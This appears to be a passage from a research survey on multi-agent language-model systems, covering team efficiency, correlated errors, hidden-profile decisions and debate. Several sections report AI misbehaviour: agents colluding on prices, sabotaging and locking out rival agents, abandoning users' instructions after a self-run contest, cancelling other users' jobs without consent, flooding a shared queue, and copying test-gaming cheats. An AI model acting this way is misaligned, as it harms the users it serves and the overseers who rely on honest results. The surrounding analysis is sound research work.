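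The separate agents were told to search only each project's core code, while the group found about half of its flaws elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods used comparable resources per flaw. The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. A fair test would give the separate agents the same 27 million tokens as the group and let them search everywhere.

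Token use per agent can also be misleading. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. The paper calls this the optimal size, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. An agent with little to do also uses few tokens, so the measure does not show that eight agents produced better software than one, or used their tokens more efficiently.

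### Faster teams with late-2026 models

Most of the teams above ran on models that developers have since replaced. *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 36 simulated jobs with 4 to 16 robot arms, such as passing long timbers from arm to arm or building a picture from coloured cubes. The agents saw only camera images, and the simulation kept running while they thought.

The researchers compared a single agent that controlled every arm, a controller with one worker per arm, workers without a controller, and an adaptive system in which one agent created helpers when it saw a use for them. Each system completed 27 to 29 of the jobs, and repeated runs of the adaptive system differed by one or two jobs, so no structure was clearly more reliable. The single agent completed at least 75 per cent of its jobs, far above the 45 per cent threshold, yet the teams did not do noticeably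 worse.

On jobs that both completed, the teams typically worked 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent. With the largest sets of arms, the median job took 22.0 hours for the single agent and 5.5 hours for the controller with its workers. Within a six-hour limit, the single agent completed 14 jobs and the teams completed 22 or 23. The efficiency measure above misses this advantage because it counts only success and computing cost.

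The controller with its workers used 1.9 times as many tokens as the adaptive system, and the workers without a controller used 1.7 times as many. In the median job, they exchanged 471 and 421 messages respectively, compared with 184 in the adaptive system. Yet they were only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as the adaptive system. Given the same freedom to create helpers, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly worked as a single agent and completed 27 jobs.

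## What happens when the agents are too alike

Many of the teams in the previous section were copies of one model. A model's output depends on its parameters and the text it receives. Copies share the same parameters, so if they also read similar instructions, they can differ only because of their separate histories and the randomness in how a model picks each word. Anthropic describes such agents as "low variance" because they often act the same where people would do different things.

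Similarity helps when agents need to match, as in agreeing on a name, and it can give them a reason to cooperate. But it hurts when a group needs its members to choose differently or catch one another's mistakes.

### What a vote among copies is worth

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

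10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942.

Suppose five agents each answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the group goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, at least three are right 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94 per cent of the time, where the 10 and the 5 count the ways in which exactly three or exactly four agents can be right. If the five always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and four of the agents add nothing. Real copies of an agent fall somewhere in between. If they give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.942 = 87 per cent of the time.

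*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures this loss by calculating an effective team size, which is the number of agents divided by the design effect described earlier. If the correlation between agents is 0.5, a team of five has an effective size of 1.7, and adding more agents can never raise it above 2. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of a small Qwen model had a correlation of about 0.97 before they exchanged any messages. When thirty copies debated these questions, their answers varied about as much as those of one copy. The measure also counts agreement on right answers, so a low effective size is a problem only when the shared answer is wrong.

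### One branch name and a flooded queue

In August 2026 Anthropic reported several cases in which agents made the same choice despite having an enormous range of options. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch named "mvp-game-loop" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository). In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent had to make something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents in this group could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

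The same habit that produces duplicate names can bring down a shared system. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

For example, if ten agents each send one request a second and the system chooses among the requests at random, each agent gets 10 per cent of the places. If one agent sends 30 requests a second while the others still send one, it gets 30/39 of the places, or 77 per cent. Once all ten do this, each is back at 10 per cent, but the system is congested because it has to read 300 requests a second instead of 10. If reading a request takes 3 milliseconds, reading takes up 90 per cent of the system's time instead of 3 per cent, which leaves little time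 for the jobs themselves. An agent that slows down alone gets a smaller share, so the agents face a social dilemma much like over-fishing.

Selfish agents of different kinds could end up in the same position. Copies probably get there faster, because they find the same trick at about the same time and no patient agents remain to keep the load down. Anthropic reports no run that mixed different models, so the experiment does not show how much of the congestion came from similarity. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules. Computer networks have long used a simpler remedy: a device that fails to get through waits a random time before trying again, and waits longer after each failure. Because the waits are random, identical agents can follow this rule and still act at different times.

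### What competition predicts about prices

Sellers that think alike can also stop competing. In the Bertrand pricing game, sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time and buyers choose the cheapest. Suppose the product costs 10 wholesale and every seller charges 15. A seller that charges 14.99 takes the whole market, and its rivals then have the same reason to undercut it. Competition should therefore drive the price down to about 10, even with only two sellers.

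If the game repeats, the threat of a price war can hold prices up. Let *n* sellers share the market at a high price and earn 1 each per round. A seller that undercuts the rest earns almost *n* once, and nothing after the price war begins. The patience threshold for repeated games, (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*), becomes

δ ≥ (*n* − 1) / *n*.

This is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so high prices should be harder to sustain in a larger group.

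Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of offers.

The agents' written agreement in the private channel is clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, since perfectly competitive sellers of the same product also charge the same price. The gap between the price and the competitive level distinguishes collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

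### Two sellers that never talk

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, measured that gap. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The instructions did not explain how demand worked or mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The products differed slightly, so a cheaper rival did not take every customer. In the main version, seller *i* sold

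*qᵢ* = 100 × e<sup>4(2 − *pᵢ*)</sup> / (1 + Σ e<sup>4(2 − *pⱼ*)</sup>)

units at a price of *pᵢ*, and each unit cost 1. The sum runs over all sellers, and the 1 beside it represents customers who buy nothing. In a single round, the equilibrium price is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92.

The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price of 1.47. With a prompt that warned against undermining profitability, their profits came close to those of a monopolist. With a prompt that pointed out that lower prices sell more, their prices still averaged 1.69. When one agent had the first prompt and the other had the second, both charged more than the competitive price, although the agent that priced lower earned more. The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little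 under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from an earlier round and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Plans that mention avoiding a price war therefore raise prices, but the effect of one inserted sentence is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

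### Whether different sellers compete harder

If similarity sustains high prices, sellers that differ should compete more. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using a similar market, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten runs per condition. They instructed patient agents to give later profits nearly full weight and short-sighted agents to count only the current round's profits.

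| Sellers | Price above the competitive 1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One agent that cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
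| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. The result for patience does not establish this. The mixed pair's 10 per cent is about halfway between the 0 for two short-sighted agents and the 22 for two patient ones, as we would expect if a short-sighted agent lowers prices by a fixed amount whatever its partner is like. The result for unequal information does not establish it either, because the study has no pair in which neither agent can see the other's prices.

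Better evidence comes from Q-learning, an older method of learning from rewards in which a program keeps a table of how well each price has paid in each situation. Earlier research that Fish and colleagues build on found that Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices high when they compete with one another. When paired with a language model, they did not respond to its attempts to hold a high price, much as Hanabi players from separate training runs misinterpret each other's hints. But a difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Prices may therefore still end up high in a market where companies use different models.

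The figures for three or more sellers need correcting because they use the competitive price for two, and competition among more sellers would lower that price. The two-seller benchmarks are identical to those in Fish and colleagues' market, which suggests that the two markets have the same demand and costs. If so, the competitive price would be about 1.33 with four sellers and 1.31 with five, and four agents charged about 23 per cent above that price and five about 15 per cent. Five agents never settled on a stable price within 1,000 rounds, but they may have been less competitive than the table implies.

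### When each agent holds part of the answer

A group should answer a factual question better than its members would alone if each of them knows something different. The hidden-profile design, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to the psychologists Stasser and Titus in 1985, tests whether it does. The experimenter gives every member facts that favour a wrong option and divides the decisive facts among them. In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four agents must choose where people should go in an emergency.

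| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| West City lies across a bridge, and its hotels have supplies | Everyone |
| East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers | Everyone |
| North Hill has a usable school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its footpaths | Everyone |
| The river is just below the bridge | Agent 1 |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | Agent 2 |
| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | Agent 3 |
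| A huge fire blocks the supply truck | Agent 4 |

Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. North Hill looks like the worst choice until they combine what they know and realise that the bridge and the tunnel are both dangerous.

Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property, with 400 decisions for each model. A majority chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5, and 17 to 36 per cent of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The weaker groups did worse than chance because the facts they shared favoured the worse option. Li, Naito and Shirado found a similar gap with 15 earlier models, which averaged 30.1 per cent in groups and 80.7 per cent alone with all the facts.

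Similarity probably contributes to these failures. Copies that read the same shared facts form the same wrong opinion, and each then hears the others confirm it. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because groups of people fail too. On three of the tasks, people's accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when it had all the facts. *Consilience* cites a 2012 review of such experiments, which found that human groups spend much more time on facts that everyone in the group already knows than on other facts.

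Li and colleagues also tested where the agents fail. On 18 tasks, they made every agent state all of its facts in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently use the decisive facts once they had them, so the main problem was that nobody had mentioned those facts. A less demanding procedure also worked well. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then the agents summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy reached 80.0 per cent, though nothing in the procedure revealed that the agents had different information.

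### When to believe a lone source

An agent that has learned to take a lone voice seriously is also easier to fool. Anthropic tested this with a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts gave overlapping reports, each covering part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener, but the liar's reports eventually contradicted the honest ones. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

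In both experiments, one source makes a claim that the others do not support. That claim is true in the hidden profile and false among the scouts, so no single level of suspicion works for both. If developers make an agent more suspicious of such claims, it will ignore the lying scout, but also the colleague who knows about the dam. Making it more trusting will lead it to listen to the colleague and follow the liar.

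An agent can do better by asking why only one source is making a claim. Honest scouts who have seen the same road contradict the liar, but nobody contradicts the agent who knows about the dam, because the others have no information about it. The scouts also report many times, so a listener can track who has been wrong, which is impossible in a single group decision. Claude Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so one model can both discount a lone liar and use information that only one agent has.

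### Debates that end in the wrong agreement

In a debate, each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and may then change its own. The group usually votes at the end. All the agents see the same question, so a debate can fail even when no agent withholds information. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer appeared but the final selection missed it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy can fall as a debate goes on, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because models often give up a correct answer to agree with the others.

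Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran debates among 23 small open models and found that agents corrected an error in 7.6 per cent of cases and abandoned a right answer in 4.0 per cent. Debate therefore helped on balance, but no more than extra attempts would have. Three agents that debated for three rounds averaged 84.4 per cent, while a majority vote among nine separate answers from one model averaged 84.8 per cent. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens.

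### Whether mixing models helps

Different models should make different mistakes, which would make combining their votes more useful. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two different agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. However, one of its comparisons is between a mixture of three models and the average of the three used separately. A developer would more likely use the best of the three, which is harder to beat.

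In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than teams made up only of their better model in six of eight cases. On difficult arithmetic, a debate between Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for Qwen agents alone. The one large exception was Llama and Ministral agents, which scored 62.0 per cent together, compared with 39.3 and 20.7 per cent in separate teams. Whether a mixture helps seems to depend on the particular models, so developers have to test each combination.

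Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned a wrong first-round majority 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of copies of one model. The advantage of mixing did not come from discussion, since a vote among separate answers from the same mixture of models beat the debate by about one percentage point. The members' ability mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 per cent, and teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6 per cent.

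Giving copies of a model different personas is easier than using several models, but it is a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues report gains from varying the personas within a team. Ferreira and colleagues found that three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points on three tests, compared with using no personas, and that more varied personas recovered only part of the loss. Some of the gain from varied personas may therefore come from reversing a loss that using personas caused.

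Models from different companies are also more alike than they look. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors matter when agents vote, because a shared wrong answer can outvote the right one. If two of five agents are right, the right answer wins when the other three choose three different wrong answers, but loses by three votes to two when they all choose the same one.

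In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The paper attributes the vote's shortfall to shared errors, but weaker models outvoting the best one could also explain it. When only one member of a mixed group is right, the group can benefit only if it has a better way than voting to identify the right answer, such as the software that scored every attempt in the search for faster programs.

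## What happens when agents receive conflicting instructions

The copies in the previous section interfered with each other because they made the same choices. Users can also create conflict between copies of one model by giving them instructions that can't all be followed.

### Three languages for one program

In its report on multi-agent systems, Anthropic describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had instructions to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each agent had its own machine, but the program ran on a fourth that all three could change. At the start, none knew the others existed. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use, and ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

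The conflict escalated in steps:

1. The three versions competed for one place, so an agent that installed its own undid another's work. The other agent saw the reversal but not the reason for it.
2. It assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose, when in fact every agent was following its user's instructions.
3. It sabotaged the other agents and protected its own version. They did the same, and the attacks became more aggressive.
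4. The fight ended when one agent locked the others out, when all but one gave up, or when all three agreed to stop. Some fights were still going when time ran out.

Game theorists call this kind of conflict "chicken." Suppose two agents can each insist on their own version of a program or yield. The program becomes unusable if both insist, and a person decides which version to keep if both yield.

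| | B stands down | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A stands down** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A holds out** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are the two cells in which one agent holds out and the other stands down. If B stands down with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from holding out and 1 + *p* from standing down, so holding out is better only if *p* is above 1/2. An agent convinced that its rivals will never stand down should therefore do so itself. A lockout changes the calculation because it prevents the rival from holding out. With these payoffs a truce isn't an equilibrium, so agents that agree to one must be considering more than their own instructions, such as the harm to the other users.

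### Truces, and force before truces

Most runs with the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98 per cent).

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intent. They apologised in notes attached to the code, removed what they had used against each other, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

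Anthropic counts some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as truces even though one agent locked the others out before later restoring their access. A Mythos Preview agent that was considering a lockout noted that it might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. More capable agents can win by force sooner, which leaves the other users' agents unable to work for a while.

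The newest model reached a truce almost every time and the oldest ones seldom did, so Anthropic's conclusion that an agent's willingness to cooperate is independent of its other abilities is stronger than the results support. However, greater capability did not stop agents from attacking first. All the models came from one company, and each run used three copies of the same model, so the experiment cannot show whether agents from different developers would recognise each other's motives as readily.

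### Settling the matter by contest

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the Rust, Go and TypeScript versions against each other and keep the one that performed best. In the run that Anthropic describes, the Rust version performed best, and the agents for Go and TypeScript accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of agents that schedule meetings and buy goods for a user, scores how much value an agent obtained for its user separately from how carefully it worked. By the first measure, two of the three users got nothing they had asked for. They may not even have cared about speed, since a company might choose Go because its staff already know the language.

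The contest was better than sabotage, but it was not neutral. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem fair and still favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents then treated the result as binding, although their users had never agreed to a contest. The contest ended the fight, but the agents would have served their users better by presenting the result as evidence and keeping all three versions until a person had decided.

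An agent can sometimes give way without dropping its user's request. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a standard procedure for agents with different owners, describes two Claude agents that wanted to edit the same code, one to fix a security flaw and the other to tidy the program. Asked separately, both said the security fix should go first. The tidying was only postponed, and the procedure left a record that people could check. This was a single demonstration with an easy answer, and taking turns would not resolve a conflict between agents that want three different languages.

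### Requests that a careful programmer could combine

Many conflicts between users have a solution that satisfies everyone. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 85 pairs of programming requests with conflicts of this kind. In a simplified example, one user wants a function's next argument to select fields, and another wants it to turn on compact output. Giving each option its own argument satisfies both users, but no mechanical merge of the two separate solutions would do so.

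A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both requests succeeded in 62 per cent of cases. Two agents working at the same time, each with one request and no knowledge of the other, succeeded in 16 per cent. The combined program usually satisfied only one user. The tasks were feasible, since the single agent succeeded in 98 per cent of cases when it could run the tests while it worked.

Telling the agents that they had a partner did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents often wrote about the right subject but read the replies late or not at all, or they agreed on a design and then built something else, much as the pairs in CooperBench did. So the agents' not knowing about one another probably doesn't fully explain the fights over the three languages either. Agents that took turns succeeded in about half of the cases, but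 with a hundred agents, each would have to wait for 99 others.

### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied users who compete for something limited but could reach a sensible compromise. They compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others, the silent teams, could not. The study has 77 scenarios in four settings:

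- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens for running jobs on a language model.
- Four programmers want their changes merged before a deadline, but the machines that test the changes cannot handle them all in time.
- Patients with urgent problems call a clinic whose calendar is full, so booking one of them means moving a routine appointment.
- Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

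All but the merging scenarios form a benchmark called MAMUBench.

In one scenario, four users' interests conflict because their work needs 288 million tokens and they have a combined budget of 100 million. Nadia has 40 jobs that a launch decision depends on, Viktor has 10 for a research paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a project that can wait until Friday. Running all of Nadia's jobs takes 72 million tokens and running five of Viktor's takes 27 million, which fits the budget if Omar and Rosa give up their places.

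If the agents do nothing, almost everyone loses. The jobs start automatically and together use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after about five hours. Most of the jobs need 15 hours and would stop about a third of the way through. Somebody has to cancel work early, but an agent that cancels its own user's jobs mainly helps the others. Agents fishing from a shared lake face much the same dilemma.

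The table compares the coordinator with teams that could talk. The first two rows give the value of completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they had moved.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
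| Merging changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured the particular request about twice as often as the teams did. Silent teams rarely honoured it. In the budget setting, they achieved only 7 and 2 per cent of the possible value, as we would expect if hardly any agents cancelled jobs in time.

Talking did not always help. In the clinic, silent teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for talking teams in the same episodes. Silent agents could still read shared notes about each patient, so the messages may have added more distraction than information.

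### Stalling, overriding and unsupported claims

In the budget setting, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent, but the number of active agents rose slightly, from about 3.3 to 4. Larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not account for the whole change.

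The clinic teams stalled differently. When Sonnet 5 agents failed to book a patient in time, they had often offered a substitute, such as a place on a waiting list or advice to go to an emergency department. Opus 5 agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Missing information only partly explains these failures. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the facts in 80 per cent of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed.

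Other agents acted too freely. The shared budget's rules let any agent cancel any job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes without it in the same scenario. A developer who looked only at the group's score would therefore favour agents that override people, even though the affected users would probably object.

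In the group orders, between 65 and 77 per cent of team episodes contained at least one edit that went against a request, such as removing a dish somebody had asked for. Agents also made claims about people that their information did not support, in 58 per cent of episodes with Opus 5 and 53 per cent with Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either behaviour caused the poor results. They also used Claude models to identify unsupported claims and missing consent, and did not check those judgements against human ones.

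Timing better explains the failed orders. In at least 94 per cent of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that made the order or booking. But in only 47 to 67 per cent had the message reached that agent's working text before it committed. Agents honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the message had arrived by then, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it had not. Late messages therefore explain some of the failures, but agents also disregarded many requests that arrived in time.

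### Fixes that suit one setting

Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, and the remedies differ because the failures do.

| Setting | Change | Result for Opus 5 | Result for Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging changes | Everyone knows the priority order, and a lead drops the last change | 81% to 97% | 78% to 97% |
| Clinic | Instructions to book the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish before the call ends | 71% to 95% | 65% to 92% |
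| Group orders | No agent can place the order until it has read its messages | 73% of failed runs rescued | 62% of failed runs rescued |

In the token budget task, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised the score in every version tested, by 13 to 57 percentage points depending on the model, the team size and the lead's powers. These teams needed someone to make a decision. In the group order task, the agents were already deciding too soon, and giving one of them sole control over placing the order made almost no difference.

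The rescue rates for group orders come from rerunning episodes that had failed. Rerunning them unchanged rescued 45.5 per cent for Opus 5 and 30.3 per cent for Sonnet 5. The requirement to read messages therefore added about 28 and 32 points, much less than the figures in the table.

In the other three settings, some improved teams did better than the coordinator, but the comparison favours the teams. The lead agent was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. The merging teams received a priority order that the coordinator had to work out for itself. A fair comparison would give the coordinator the same guidance. These fixes also need somebody with the authority to appoint a lead or set priorities. Users from different organisations may have nobody with that authority, and might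 have to rely on contracts or mediation instead.

### One agent with several users

Even the coordinator achieved only 64 and 32 per cent of the possible value from the token budget. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 models, each acting as a coordinator that answers to several people. In one test, the agent receives requests from people of different rank, such as a chief executive who wants to halt a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. The agent has to follow the person with more authority and carry out the accepted requests exactly.

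Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent, and GLM-5.3, one of the best, from 94.2 to 91.2. But disagreement may not be the only cause, because the two sets of requests were different. When the researchers kept only the requests from the users with the most authority, Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini by 6, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7 points worse. For those last two models, the requests in the conflicting set may have been harder.

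A scheduling test gives clearer evidence that serving several people is difficult in itself. The agent had to find a meeting time that suited every required attendee, and the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1 per cent of cases. When four models were given the same calendars and constraints but one organiser spoke for all the participants, their success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0 to 94.4 per cent when the calendars were available from the start. Simulated people played the participants, and a weaker simulator lowered the scores, so the differences are more informative than the scores themselves.

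An agent that serves several people also learns things that it must not pass on. In a third test, an agent held confidential information that only some users had a right to see, while others tried to persuade it to reveal more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78 out of 100 for keeping the information private when several users were present, and 90 when it was alone with the unauthorised user. GPT-5.2 scored 100 with several users and 68 alone with the unauthorised user. However, when several users were present, it served authorised users properly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly always when they were alone with it. Separate agents avoid part of this problem because none of them can reveal information that only another agent has seen.

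The order of requests can also determine whose wishes an agent follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 openly available models contradictory instructions. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one between 72 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. They studied conflicts between sources such as a user, an operator and a saved note, but a coordinator that receives a list of users' requests could have the same bias. In the budget scenario above, the coordinator's message listed Nadia's urgent jobs first and Rosa's postponable project last, so a bias towards the first request would have looked like good judgement. Rerunning the scenario with the names in a different order would show how much of the coordinator's success came from weighing the requests.

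## How cheating and errors spread between agents

The agents in the previous section damaged one another's work because their instructions conflicted. Agents that share a goal can also copy bad behaviour from each other. Most of the experimental evidence is about reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a task by cheating its test.

Suppose an agent has to write a program that adds up the prices in a basket. One of the tests wrongly requires prices of 3, 4 and 5 to total 13. A correct program returns 12 and fails that test. The agent can pass by adding a rule that returns 13 for this basket, but that makes the program wrong. An honest agent leaves the program correct and reports the faulty test.

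### Experiments with a faulty test

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with programming problems of this kind. Vaid preregistered the design, sample size and analysis of each experiment. Vaid instructed every agent not to change the tests, bypass them or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if it could not finish honestly.

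In most team conditions, agents could open a record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Since one test was faulty, it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. In several experiments, Vaid put a cheat in the record beforehand and varied one feature at a time, such as its label or the number of cheats.

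To count cheating, a program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models checked them without being given the experimental condition. A general formula that happened to fit the wrong test counted as honest.

The total of 20,111 agents from six models overstates the number of independent subjects. An agent that worked for four rounds counts four times, and nearly half of the total comes from one experiment with 12 networks. At least 80 per cent of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

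### The effect of one accepted cheat

Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In the first round, 33 per cent of agents in teams of 4 and 16 cheated, even though the record was empty and they had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team members did.

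Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from the live teams, where nobody controlled which agents saw a cheat. They may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because cheats were more likely to appear in teams whose problem tempted agents to cheat anyway.

A later experiment gives a better estimate, because Vaid decided how many accepted cheats each agent saw. The table shows how many agents then cheated.

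| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single cheat produced most of the effect. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it added 52 percentage points, well short of the 90-point gap in the live teams. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

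### Permission or a method

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns a method that works and gets a sign that the method is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied it when it was labelled "accepted", and 68 per cent still did when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

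Approval therefore matters, but many agents cheat without it. Even agents working alone cheated more often when they saw a working cheat as anonymous code (12 of 60 cases, compared with 4 of 60 without it). Every correct program had failed, so the cheat may have been the only example of code that passed.

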